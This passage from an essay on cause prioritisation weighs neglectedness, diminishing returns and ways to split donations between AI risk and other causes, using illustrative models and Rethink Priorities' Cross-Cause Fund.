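As before, V is importance, k is tractability and R is resources, with 1 for AI and 0 for the alternative. When η is 1, returns are logarithmic and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When η is 0, the next dollar does the same good however much money a cause has, so neglectedness doesn't matter. A negative η means increasing returns. Equal tractability now means that a dollar would solve the same share of either problem if their budgets were equal.

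The table assumes that AI is ten times as important as the alternative and equally tractable.

| η | Value of the next dollar after a tenfold rise in budget | Break-even credence if AI has a fifth of the alternative's resources | Break-even credence if AI has twice the alternative's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of what it was | 2% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 0.375 | 42% | 5.5% | 13% |
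| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 316% | 22% | 7% |

In the third column, importance makes AI ten times as attractive, and neglectedness multiplies that by up to five. Without neglectedness, the credence needed to rank AI first rises from 2% to 10%, which many doubters would still meet. A donor with a credence of 20% ranks AI first at every η from 0 to 1. A donor with a credence of 3% does so only if η is above about 0.75, so her case for AI depends on neglectedness.

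If AI has more money than the alternative cause, the critics' argument strengthens the case for AI, because anyone who thinks crowding matters little should worry less about AI becoming crowded.

The choice of η matters most when budgets are very different. Global health gets about $300 billion a year, 6,000 times Hilton's estimate of what the world spent on AI risk in 2020. With logarithmic returns, that gap makes a dollar 6,000 times as valuable in AI as in global health, other things being equal. With η at 0.5, a dollar is 77 times as valuable in AI, and with η at 0 the gap makes no difference. An advantage of several thousandfold over global health therefore depends heavily on η if it comes from AI's small budget. The comparison with factory farming hardly depends on η, because AI was less than twice as neglected as factory farming on the same estimate.

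### What determines the rate

*Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) relates η to the supply of good opportunities. Suppose a funder ranks every way to spend money on a cause and funds the best first. If accepting opportunities half as good doubles the total she can spend, returns are logarithmic and η is 1. If it quadruples the total, η is 0.5. In general, if the total she can spend on opportunities above a given standard is proportional to that standard raised to the power −α, then η is 1/α.

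Funders have used different values. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with an η of 0.375, which implies that halving the standard allows about six times as much spending. Open Philanthropy later wrote that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. The 0.375 figure is weak evidence about returns to AI research, because GiveWell is a charity evaluator known mainly for its work on global health.

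In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose model Open Philanthropy cites for logarithmic returns, gave an example closer to research. A field has 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the one before. Researchers who start with the easiest solve about 49 problems for 200 units of effort, 62 for 400 and 76 for 800, so each doubling solves another 13 or 14. In the comments on the 2024 post, he still favoured this kind of model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought a flatter curve might suit a funder of research, who can always find plenty of mediocre projects to pay for.

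All of these models assume that people take the best opportunities first. *Against neglectedness* doubts this, noting that only four of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming. A commenter replied that returns diminish even if people choose at random, since some will take the best opportunities by luck. That is true, but returns can diminish very slowly. If others have taken 50 of 100 opportunities at random, a newcomer who can recognise the best one left can expect to find roughly the second best of the original 100. If they have taken 90, the newcomer can still expect to find about the ninth best. Had the others always taken the best one left, the newcomer would get the 51st best in the first case and the 91st best in the second.

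The less a donor trusts how others spend money on a problem, the less a large existing budget should deter her, provided she can choose better. Returns may also fall more slowly on large problems as spending grows. The essay contrasts building a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. There is vastly more to do on governance, so it should take much more money before the easy work runs out.

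The essay suggests estimating the rate from a cause's own history by comparing how much of the problem people had solved at different levels of total spending. This could work for a disease with good records, but it would be very hard for AI risk because researchers have no agreed measure of how much of the problem they have solved.

### The cost of starting from nothing

Returns can also rise before they fall. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) describes looking into the welfare of baitfish, of fish bred to stock lakes and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody seemed to work on these problems, which at first looked like an advantage. But a newcomer has to build the knowledge from scratch, start an organisation staffed by beginners with no mentors, and persuade donors to care about a problem they have never heard of. By contrast, someone who wants to fund a suicide hotline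 can give to an existing one.

In an invented example, the first $2 million spent on a new cause goes to learning and hiring and saves no lives, and each further $1 million saves 500 lives. An established cause saves 250 lives for every $1 million.

| Total spent | Lives saved in the new cause | Lives saved in the established cause |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 250 |
| $4 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
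| $10 million | 4,000 | 2,500 |

A donor with $1 million should choose the established cause unless she expects others to fund the new one too, while a donor with $10 million should choose the new one. The right choice depends on the size of the whole investment, which a formula for the next dollar leaves out. St Jules suggested in the comments that neglectedness and tractability should both refer to an investment of a stated size. saulius agreed that the formula remains true by definition, but found it easier to think directly about what work on a new cause could achieve.

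saulius calls this only a minor argument against new causes, because trying one also reveals how promising it is. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about information, and for that reason isn't sure that returns increase even on a very small scale. Open Philanthropy reports from a decade of grantmaking that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. Its examples include its early support for the Yes in My Backyard movement, which campaigns for more housing and later won major reforms in New York and California. This is evidence from experience, but a funder looking back on its successes can't easily show what would have happened without its money.

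The set-up work already done for AI may now be a reason to continue. In a podcast interview quoted under saulius's post, MacAskill described returns as an S-shaped curve, with an early stage in which people have to work out how they can contribute at all. He thought war between great powers might matter as much as AI, but effective altruists had already built the organisations and knowledge that AI work needs. On this argument, the earlier work on AI gave it an advantage over more neglected causes.

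A commenter in 2021 placed AI research at the far left of the curve, because nobody was building anything like a dangerous AI and papers could only inform more papers. That describes the field poorly today, because researchers can test safety methods on highly capable systems. Some narrower topics, such as artificial suffering, may still be near the start of the curve.

### Movements and technologies

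Increasing returns can last well beyond the start-up stage. Feng (2026), in *Is neglectedness a reliable criterion for marginal impact?*, accepts that returns diminish when pieces of work are separate and their benefits simply add up, as with bednets. But some work becomes more valuable as more people join in. A technical standard is more useful when more companies follow it, campaigning for a new law may achieve nothing until the law passes, and people get better at a task with practice. Feng thinks most real causes follow an S-shaped curve, with progress that is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off.

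Solar power is Feng's main example. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, yet solar produces only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that further investment lowers costs, speeds adoption and encourages people to build the storage and grids that make solar more useful. A donor looking for neglected technologies might choose geothermal energy and miss these gains. Feng makes the same argument about alternatives to meat. Advocates have helped secure over $2 billion in public funding for them, but producers still need factories and experience before they can grow quickly.

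Falling costs don't prove that the next donated dollar does more good than the one before. If every doubling of solar capacity cuts costs by the same percentage, a given investment cuts them by less as capacity grows, although more buyers then benefit from the cut. Private investors may also pay for the next solar farm without help. Feng doesn't claim that well-funded causes are better in general, and grants that a donor may attract others to a neglected field but only duplicate existing work in a crowded one.

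*Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) makes a similar argument about social movements. Abolitionists ended slavery in the British Empire and the United States, while it was highly profitable, by mobilising large numbers of people and forming alliances, such as the one between Quakers and evangelical Christians. The post concludes that effective altruists should be willing to join popular movements with urgent moral aims.

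The abolitionists' victory shows that a large movement can achieve something a small one can't, but not how much each additional supporter contributed or whether late supporters mattered more than early ones. A commenter replied that nobody thinks extra effort on a popular cause is wasted, but that people have limited time and money and need a reason to expect these to achieve more there than elsewhere. To answer that, advocates of joining a large movement would have to identify something it lacks that a newcomer could supply.

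### Problems that pay off only when solved

*Against neglectedness* describes clustered value problems, where nearly all the good comes when the last piece of work is complete. For example, a vaccine protects nobody until it is finished. If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones. The essay concludes that every hour of work on these problems is worth the same and that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

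That conclusion is hasty when others would finish the work anyway and an extra person only makes success come sooner. Suppose a vaccine needs 1,000 years of one person's work. If 100 people are on the project, one extra year of work brings the vaccine forward by a hundredth of a year, or about four days. If ten people are on it, the gain is about 37 days. An extra year of work is equally useful at every stage of a project, but it saves ten times as much time in the project with a tenth of the staff. Neglectedness therefore counts in full, even though the problem is all or nothing.

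AI research may face a deadline instead, because researchers need to make AI safe before somebody builds a dangerous system. The value of an extra dollar then depends on how likely it is to decide whether they finish in time. Nobody knows how much research is enough, so how a donor expects returns to change as funding grows depends on how much they think is needed. The figures below are invented.

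| Belief about the total cost of success | Added chance of success from raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion | Added chance from raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be $1–10 billion, $10–100 billion or $100 billion–$1 trillion | 33% | 33% | Logarithmic, if the total is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale |
| Equally likely to be any amount from $1 billion to $100 billion | 9% | 91% | Constant |
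| Certain to be between $90 billion and $100 billion | 0% | 100% | None, then very high |

A donor who can't tell whether success will cost a few billion dollars or hundreds of billions can treat an all-or-nothing problem as having logarithmic returns. But if she is sure that it will cost at least $90 billion, a small budget for the problem makes her donation less likely to help, because her money achieves nothing unless others provide the rest.

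It is uncertain how far AI safety is an all-or-nothing problem. It would be one if the slightest error in an AI's goals could lead to disaster. But if better tests and monitoring each remove some of the danger, partial progress has value and returns are more likely to diminish from the start.

### Laws and mentors

Returns follow a different pattern for a law that needs a majority, rising as expected support nears the threshold and falling beyond it. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100, and the errors in advocates' forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five votes. The chance that one more supporter changes the result is about 1 in 37,000 if advocates expect 30 votes, 1% if they expect 40, 8% if they expect 50, and 1% again if they expect 60.

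Support for a new AI law may therefore be worth most when the contest is close, even if many people are already campaigning for it. Early campaigning can still help if it turns a hopeless bill into a close contest, but its value then depends on what later campaigners do. A donor who judges AI policy only by how few people work on it would miss this.

When a field is short of mentors, an extra mentor can add much more than an extra newcomer. Suppose ten mentors can each train five newcomers a year, and 100 people want to join. One more applicant adds no trained workers, while one more mentor adds five a year. A count of the people in the field doesn't capture this difference. Feng suggests that AI safety may lack qualified researchers more than money, in which case a donor would do best to pay for training, and an experienced researcher might be worth far more than one would guess from the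 field's budget.

A commenter on *Against neglectedness* proposed measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. If good done is proportional to effective resources, quadrupling a field's funding doubles the value of the next worker. If good done grows with the logarithm of effective resources, the extra funding doesn't change that value. More funding doesn't make the next worker less useful under either assumption, so someone choosing a career shouldn't treat a field as crowded just because it is well funded.

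### Personal fit

*Against neglectedness* argues that small numbers of unusual people solve most problems, and that someone may contribute far more to one cause than to another. It therefore recommends that people who work on a problem themselves compare pairs of a cause and a person instead of causes alone.

80,000 Hours answered that its framework already allows personal fit to make up to a hundredfold difference. It believes the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median worker. If someone is ten times as productive in climate work as in AI, that advantage offsets a tenfold difference in resources under logarithmic returns, and a hundredfold difference if η is 0.5. The essay's point is strongest for researchers and founders who know where they would excel. It matters much less to donors, because their money is equally useful whatever their talents.

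### Whether the objections change the ranking

In the comments on *Against neglectedness*, Caspar Oesterheld linked to an earlier article of his that made some of the same points, including that returns diminish more slowly when a problem is large. A reader later asked how far 80,000 Hours had dealt with the issues it raised. A staff member replied that these issues probably narrow the gap between AI and climate change but don't reverse the order. Partly because of them, 80,000 Hours' overall judgement already put the two causes closer together than a simple use of the formula would.

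The reply gives no figures, but its force can be roughly calculated. The US government's $8 billion a year for climate change was 160 times Hilton's estimate of world spending on AI risk in 2020. Neglectedness then gives AI a 160-fold advantage with logarithmic returns, about a 13-fold advantage with η at 0.5, and none with η at 0. Including climate spending by other governments and companies would raise the first two figures. Slowly diminishing returns therefore can't put climate change ahead if AI is at least as important and tractable, but they can for someone who thinks climate work would be twenty times as valuable as AI work if both were equally funded. 80,000 Hours' answer thus depends on its belief that AI matters more, which a doubter doesn't fully share.

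Others defend neglectedness as a first filter, to help people decide which causes to study. *Against neglectedness* partly agrees, granting that neglectedness would roughly track the value of entering a field if everything else were equal. But it argues that many other things affect that value, and that even a brief look at the actual opportunities in a cause provides much better evidence. The essay objects to 80,000 Hours multiplying neglectedness by the other factors as their equal and citing a lack of it as a reason to stay away from a cause.

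One defender of neglectedness argued that in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the work anyway. The author replied that this depends on how much of the necessary work is already under way. A newcomer is harder to replace in a field with a third of the people it needs than in one with half, even if the first field is much larger. A field with thousands of workers could still be short of people if the problem needed tens of thousands.

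Open Philanthropy comes close to using neglectedness as a filter. Since 2012 it has looked at hundreds of causes, starting with brief investigations in which staff interview experts and find out who else is working on a problem. It then studies the promising causes in more depth and enters a field only if it expects to find enough grants that meet its standard for cost-effectiveness. Under this approach, low spending on a cause is a good reason to investigate it, but high spending is a weaker reason to reject it without investigation, because a brief investigation takes little effort compared with the good that could be lost by missing an opportunity in a very important field.

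## The view that resources should be spread across causes

A cause ranks first if the next dollar does more good there than anywhere else. Returns usually diminish as a cause receives more money, and after enough of it another cause ranks first, so the top cause shouldn't necessarily get every dollar. Two people can therefore agree that AI ranks first today and still disagree about whether altruists should give it a fifth of their money or nearly all of it.

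Some advocates of spreading money across causes appeal only to diminishing returns. Others would spread it even if returns did not diminish, because they are unsure about morality, dislike risk or expect to learn more.

### How to divide a budget

Suppose AI and one alternative share a fixed budget, and returns are logarithmic in both. Let A be a cause's expected importance multiplied by its tractability, and R its resources. The good done by the next dollar is proportional to A ÷ R. Whenever this figure is higher for one cause, moving a dollar there from the other increases the total good. The budget does the most good when no such move is left, which happens when

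A₁ ÷ R₁ = A₀ ÷ R₀

with 1 for AI and 0 for the alternative. Resources are then in the same ratio as the values of A, so AI's share of the budget is A₁ ÷ (A₁ + A₀). With more causes, the share of each is its own A divided by the sum of all of them.

A donor might think there is a 20% chance that AI work is worth 10 and an 80% chance that it is worthless, while an equally tractable alternative is worth 1. AI's expected importance is then 2, twice the alternative's, so it should get two thirds of the budget, or $60 million out of $90 million. At that split, the next dollar does equal expected good in either cause, so neither ranks first. Because AI then has twice the alternative's money, the break-even credence is 20%, the same as the donor's credence.

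| Credence that AI work is worth 10 | AI's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 91% |

A small change in credence can reverse a ranking but only slightly changes the best split. Even a donor who is certain about AI leaves 9% for the alternative. This is partly a quirk of the logarithmic curve, on which the first dollars in any cause do enormous good, so every worthwhile cause gets something. But real causes have start-up costs that a small share may not cover.

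The split also depends on how fast returns diminish. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to resources raised to the power η, the ratio of the two budgets should be (A₁ ÷ A₀) raised to the power 1/η. For the donor with a 20% credence, AI's share rises from 67% when η is 1 to 80% when η is 0.5 and 86% when η is 0.375, and it approaches 100% as η approaches zero. Someone who thinks returns diminish slowly should therefore want altruists to concentrate their money more.

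### Small donors and large ones

The two-thirds share applies to all the money in the two causes, but a donor controls only her own. Suppose other people have given $20 million to AI and $70 million to the alternative. By the same donor's estimates, the next dollar does seven times as much good in AI. Her $1,000 won't noticeably change that, so she should give all of it to AI. If she divided it equally, she would lose 43% of the expected good. A person choosing a career is in the same position, since one more worker seldom changes which cause needs workers most.

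A donor with $300 million does change the figures. She should give the first $120 million to AI, which brings its total to $140 million, twice the alternative's. She should then divide the remaining $180 million two to one in favor of AI. In total, she would give $240 million to AI and $60 million to the alternative. If other people had already given AI $200 million, the alternative would rank first, and a small donor with the same 20% credence should give everything to the alternative.

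Small donors can misallocate their money if they all give at the same time. If 10,000 people with $30,000 each saw that AI ranked first and gave it everything, AI would end up with $320 million and the alternative with $70 million, and the next dollar would do more than twice as much good in the alternative. If they gave one after another and checked the totals first, they would reach the best split even if each gave to only one cause.

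The loss from this mistake depends on how much money each cause already has. In this example, the 10,000 donors lose only about 3.5% of the good they could have done, because AI started with so little money. Giving everything to the alternative would have lost 71%. But if AI had started with $60 million and the alternative with $30 million, which is already the right ratio, putting all the new money into AI would lose about 19%. Coordination therefore matters most once a cause is no longer badly neglected.

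The advice to small donors also assumes that they can work out what a small gift achieves. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) object that the usual methods of assessing charities assume something about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. If benefits come in lumps, as when a campaign wins or loses a vote, a donor can still compare average benefits, but only if she knows the odds.

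### When moral views have no common unit

Open Philanthropy spread its money in two ways. Oehlsen writes that within its global health and wellbeing portfolio, it tried to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar spent on each programme did equal good. This is the reasoning behind the proportional split, and it requires a single measure of good for every programme.

Open Philanthropy had no such measure for comparing worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual beliefs. Under its plan, called worldview diversification, each worldview gets a budget, and the funder looks for the best grants by that worldview's standards.

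Suppose a donor gives 20% credence to a moral view on which only AI work matters and 80% to one on which only malaria work matters. For simplicity, suppose also that returns are constant. If she picks an exchange rate for comparing value between the views and maximises expected value, she should give her whole budget to AI work if a dollar of it is worth more than four times as much on the first view as a dollar of malaria work is on the second. If it is worth less than that, she should give her whole budget to malaria work.

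Nash bargaining, a method from game theory, needs no exchange rate because it treats the two views as negotiators. It picks the split that maximises the product of what each side gains, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that view. If x is AI's share, the product is x^0.2 × (1 − x)^0.8, which is highest when x is 20%. Multiplying all the values on the AI view by 1,000 multiplies the product for every split by the same factor, so the best split is still 20%. This also protects the donor from fanaticism, because enormous stakes on one view don't give it the whole budget.

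The drawback of worldview diversification is that a view gets no more money when the stakes on it really are high. If both moral views value an extra life saved equally, the donor can compare the stakes directly, and bargaining throws that information away. The method also makes little sense for doubts about facts, such as whether AI systems will become dangerous, because the donor can count lives in either case. It is therefore most useful to people who are torn about how much future generations or animals matter, and least useful to people who accept one moral view but doubt the evidence about AI.

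### What a risk-averse donor is trying to avoid

A donor is risk-averse if she would accept less good on average in return for more certainty. One simple way to model this is to take the square root of the good done in each outcome before averaging, so the step from 0 to 1 counts for more than the step from 9 to 10.

| Option | Expected good | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|
| AI work, with a 20% chance of 10 units and otherwise none | 2 | 0.63 |
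| The alternative, with 1 unit for certain | 1 | 1 |

This donor turns down AI work even though its expected good is twice as high. If she can divide her money and returns are constant, she prefers to give 29% to AI. The expected good of that split is 1.29 units, 36% less than if she gave everything to AI.

It's hard to say why a donor should accept that loss. People have good reason to avoid risk with their own money, because a second car is less useful than a first. But being saved matters as much to the tenth person a donor saves as to the first. Avoiding risk may give her only the knowledge that she personally achieved something.

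Many donors care how risky their giving is. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, asked what people would want to know before giving away $20 million. One reader replied that global development seems to offer many "sure bets", while AI work has a high chance of achieving nothing or doing harm. The reader wanted researchers to look for safer projects in AI and bolder ones in development, so that donors could choose a level of risk without changing causes.

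The donor might instead want to protect the total good that all altruists do. The 29% then applies to their combined money. As long as altruists together have put less than that share into AI, a small, risk-averse donor should still give everything to AI, because her gift brings the group closer to the split she prefers.

Or she might most want to avoid terrible outcomes for the world. This makes AI work more attractive, because an AI catastrophe would be one. Commenting on an announcement by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, St Jules expected people who focus on avoiding the worst to prioritise risks of astronomical suffering, if they have some idea how to reduce them. But the same attitude counts against AI work that might backfire. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, noted that a highly risk-averse person who gives even 1% weight to effects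 more than 500 years away might refuse to fund some work on catastrophic risks for fear of raising the risk of extinction.

So risk aversion doesn't always favour malaria over AI. A donor who appeals to it should say whether she fears having no effect, wasting altruists' money or leaving the world exposed to disaster.

### The argmax debate

Another argument for spreading resources is that a community still has more to learn about which causes are best. In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin and Jan criticise the habit of scoring causes and sending everyone to the top one. Argmax is the mathematical operation that picks the option with the highest value. They think this approach works well for placing one more worker or donation when people already know their options and their estimates are fairly stable. If a whole community uses it, they expect one cause to become so crowded that it runs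 short of mentors and support staff, while nobody looks for anything better. If two causes are close, people may also keep switching as estimates change, and Gavin and Jan say they have seen people lose years this way.

They propose softmax, which gives each option a weight proportional to e^(value ÷ temperature). Someone who uses it to choose restaurants might go to the best one 70% of the time, the second best 20% and the third best 5%. If two causes have values of 2 and 1, the better one gets 55% of the weight at a temperature of 5, 73% at a temperature of 1, and over 99% at a temperature of 0.2. The community should start with a high temperature, when it knows little, and lower it as it learns. Some people should then work on the second-best cause even if everyone agrees on the ranking.

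Softmax is a poor formula for deciding how much each cause should get. It leaves out the money a cause already has and the rate at which returns diminish. The shares it gives also change if someone measures value in single lives instead of thousands of lives, unless she adjusts the temperature to match. In the example with values of 2 and 1, it gives the two-thirds share that is best under logarithmic returns only if the temperature is about 1.44. Gavin and Jan acknowledge that their analogy to formal methods is inexact.

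They also concede that argmax could produce all the same benefits if people applied it to complete plans, taking into account mentors, room for funding and each person's strengths. They call this "enlightened argmax", but doubt that people can calculate it. They say that in practice many people take the top cause from 80,000 Hours and adjust it slightly for themselves. A reader of *We can do better than argmax* on LessWrong, another discussion site, thought that diminishing returns and changes in what matters most already explain most of the need for variety.

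The chance to learn about other causes is a further reason to spread resources, and it applies even to a donor who is trying to maximise expected value. Suppose a community plans to spend $100 million on AI, and a $1 million study has a 2% chance of finding a cause where the whole sum would do twice as much good. The expected gain is 2% of $100 million, or the equivalent of $2 million spent on AI, which is twice the cost of the study.

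Gavin and Jan also point to the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate whichever option looks best. If ten causes are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Spreading money across causes limits the damage if the top cause ranks first only because of such an error. But a donor can also correct the estimates, lowering the high ones most where the evidence is weakest, and then compare them again. This correction could be large for AI because the evidence about its tractability is poor. If AI still ranks first afterwards, the optimizer's curse gives no further reason to spread money across causes.

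The strongest argument for variety may come from problems that need many things to go right together. Jan worked on policy during the Covid pandemic, and the essay describes good national responses as combinations of many measures, none of them decisive alone. If AI risk is like this, altruists should fund a range of approaches to it. This supports spreading money within AI, and across other causes only where they contribute to the same goal.

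### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which combines most of these reasons in one model. It pools donations and divides them among eight other funds, which cover global health, farmed and wild animals, nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* describes the fund's aim as giving where "a marginal dollar does the most good". Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in how it divides money among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation.

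The model starts with estimates of what each fund achieves per dollar and how quickly that falls as the fund grows. It then scores the funds under 14 worldviews, which differ in how much they value animals and the far future and in how they treat risk. Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a credence. The model divides an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money. At launch, it did this with nine methods for combining the worldviews, including Nash bargaining, and took a weighted average of the results, but the version in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* uses six methods.

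Animal welfare got 46% of the allocation at launch, according to a commenter. The other 54% covered global health and all the catastrophic risks, so AI got less than that. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that animal work scores well because it can help very many animals cheaply and its effects are easier to observe. It also gives several reasons for not putting everything into AI, including that much AI work is speculative and that even a little aversion to risk or doubt about the far future weakens the case for doing so.

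Some of the worldviews discount estimates of very good outcomes, which matters for AI work. One gives progressively less weight to estimates in the top 2.5% of a fund's simulated results. If AI work has a 1% chance of being extremely valuable and is otherwise worthless, all of its value falls in the discounted part. If the chance is 20%, most of its value falls outside it. Rethink Priorities says the exact threshold is a judgement call.

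Commenters disputed several of these choices. One doubted that so much should go to ordinary animal charities when AI might soon make their work irrelevant. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the model already cut the value of work outside AI by 40%, a figure based on his own judgement and informal conversations with several people, some of them at AI labs. He said that a 90% cut would not raise AI's share much, and would lower the total share for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applied to nuclear and biological work. This suggests that the allocation depends less on forecasts about AI than on how the model treats risk and combines moral views.

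In reply to another commenter's question about the far future, Duffy confirmed that giving almost any weight to effects more than 500 years away can make work on catastrophic risks outweigh everything else under a single worldview. Five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, therefore ignore effects beyond 100 years. She also named as a weakness that the model favours AI by assuming the time of perils hypothesis and including no scenario in which extinction risk stays constant.

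Nick Laing, a commenter on the EA Forum, objected in the Rethink Priorities discussion that the research team leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and that none of its members seemed to have a special interest in global health. He had asked an AI system to classify their past work. Davis replied that the project's leader had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, that no organisation in the movement is unbiased, and that critics can inspect the published assumptions. Laing's worry is reasonable for a model with so many judgement calls, but it would be stronger if someone showed that plausible changes to the inputs shift the allocation towards global health.

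The fund's size raises a more basic problem. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports a first payout of just over $700,000, less than half of one of the model's $2 million steps. Diminishing returns can justify dividing $200 million, but hardly $700,000 when each recipient fund handles much larger sums. Rethink Priorities answers that each gift is part of a "megadonor". That would be right if the other $199 million were coming, or if other donors followed the same split. Otherwise, a donor who accepts a single measure of good would do better to give everything to the fund that currently scores highest.

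Rethink Priorities argues that putting everything into one cause requires extremely high confidence in one's moral judgements. But a cause can have the highest expected value even if it probably isn't the best one, and a donor who moves money away from it then does less good on average, however unsure she is. Her uncertainty is a reason to split a small gift only if it is moral uncertainty and she has no exchange rate between moral views, or if she accepts a form of risk aversion that applies to her own gift.

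The fund also has trouble measuring marginal value. A commenter pointed out that its estimate for The Humane League, an animal charity, relied on average results from past spending. Duffy agreed that the marginal figure was the one that mattered, but said the best estimates they could find were averages. To allow for diminishing returns, she had cut one of her two estimates by 70%, a figure she called a rough guess.

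### Personal fit

People differ in what they are good at, so a community of workers should spread out more than a community of small donors. 80,000 Hours allows that fit can make up to a hundredfold difference in productivity. Suppose the ratio of people's productivity in AI to their productivity in their best alternative ranges from 1/100 to 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If AI work is ten times as valuable as the alternative for someone equally good at both, a person should choose AI unless they are more than ten times as productive in the alternative. A quarter of people are, so they should work on something else even though everyone agrees that AI ranks first.

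This result depends on the hundredfold range being common. If nobody's productivity differed by more than a factor of three between the two causes, everyone in the example should choose AI. The best people in a field may far outperform the median worker, but many of their strengths, such as intelligence and persistence, would help them in other fields too. Their lead is therefore weak evidence that one person's productivity varies as much between fields. People also find it hard to judge their fit for work they haven't tried.

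Fit matters in another way when posts are limited. Suppose there is one post in AI and one in preventing pandemics. Ana would do 10 units of good in the AI post and 9 in the other, while Ben would do 6 and 2. Both would do more good in AI. But if Ana takes the AI post and Ben takes the other, they do 12 units in total, and if they swap, they do 15. So Ana should work on pandemics even though she is the better AI researcher, because her lead over Ben is larger there.

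Readers of Gavin and Jan's essay disagreed about whether this is happening. One worried that the essay would discourage people from working on AI alignment, and thought too few effective altruists, especially the most talented, were doing so. Another thought too few people worldwide worked on it but too large a fraction of effective altruists did. A third thought other fields were making little progress because their best people kept leaving for AI, and that some of those fields might be critical to making AI go well. Gavin and Jan wrote that they both spend most of their time on AI.

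## Whether neglect is itself evidence that a cause matters less

So far, a small budget has counted only in a cause's favour. But if other funders are well informed and want the same things as the donor, a cause may have little money because they looked at it and found it worth little. The small budget should then lower her credence that the cause is important, even as it raises the cause's neglectedness score. Since the formula multiplies the two, these effects work against each other.

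*Complications evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) points out that the number of people or dollars in a field matters only as a proxy for how much good a newcomer could do there. The proxy fails if whatever keeps money away also keeps the newcomer from doing much good.

### What informed funders do to the formula

A small model shows how far it can fail. Suppose returns are logarithmic and other people spend R on a cause. Let S be the cause's importance multiplied by its tractability, as far as the donor can tell, and let u be the part of that product she can't see. It is positive for causes that are better than they look, negative for causes that are worse, and zero on average. The total good done is

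(S + u) × ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next dollar does (S + u) ÷ R, or (S + u) × n if n stands for neglectedness, which is 1 ÷ R. The donor knows S and n but not u, so she has to use the average u among causes that look as good and have as little money:

expected good from the next dollar = (S + average u, given S and n) × n

If funders pick causes at random, a small budget is no evidence about u. The average of u is zero whatever the budget, so the next dollar does S × n good on average, and a cause that is twice as neglected is twice as good a place to give. The same is true if funders choose carefully but by values unrelated to the donor's.

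Now suppose every funder can see u, shares the donor's values and gives wherever the next dollar does the most good. They will move money between causes until (S + u) ÷ R is the same for every cause they fund, so a cause with a tenth of another's money must have a tenth of its true importance and tractability. Neglectedness then doesn't predict which of these causes would make the best use of the next dollar. If the first dollar to a cause can do only limited good, which the logarithmic curve doesn't allow for, some causes will get no money, and these most neglected causes will be the worst places to give.

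Real funders fall in between. In the invented example below, two causes look equally good to the donor, with S at 10 for each. Others spend $10 million on the first, which is exactly as good as it looks, and $1 million on the second.

| How others choose | Average u for the second cause | Value of the next dollar there, relative to the first cause |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 10 times |
| Partly informed, with partly shared values | −6 | 4 times |
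| Fully informed, with the same values | −9 | The same |

The middle row has the same effect as setting η to about 0.6 in the more general break-even formula. A donor who trusts other funders should therefore give neglectedness less weight, even if returns are logarithmic. She can't avoid this discount by comparing only causes she judges equally important and tractable, because the two causes in the table already look equal to her and the discount comes from information that other funders have and she lacks.

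### How much other funders know

In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency*, Karnofsky compared philanthropy to a financial market in which traders quickly buy any bargain. When he started GiveWell, he expected to find plenty of bargains because he thought donors followed good stories instead of good ideas, but he found fewer than he had hoped. GiveWell's best guess at a promising field that everyone ignored was meta-research, the study of how to make research more reliable, yet several major funders were already interested in it. Even asteroid detection was getting tens of millions of dollars.

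He still thought that some causes were extremely underfunded and that almost nobody chose causes strategically. But he no longer assumed that a cause was neglected just because it sounded odd or lacked a moving story, since one or two unusual funders can provide all the money a field needs. To know whether a cause is neglected, someone has to find out who is working on it.

Most individual donors' choices are very little evidence of a cause's value. Niehaus, in *Theory of Good Intentions*, reports that only 3% of American donors claim to have compared charities' effectiveness. *How efficient is the charitable market* observes that a donor can easily buy more healthy life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, than through the Make-A-Wish Foundation. *Market efficiency of philanthropy*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, explains that investors mainly want the highest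 return, while donors often have other motives and disagree about morality. A low share price is therefore much better evidence that a company is bad than a small budget is that a cause is unimportant. The choices of large foundations and governments are better evidence than those of individual donors, provided these institutions considered the cause at all.

### A worked example

A donor has a 30% credence that AI is highly important before she learns what anyone spends on it. She then learns that spending is low. She thinks the probability of low spending is 0.4 if AI is highly important and 0.8 if it isn't.

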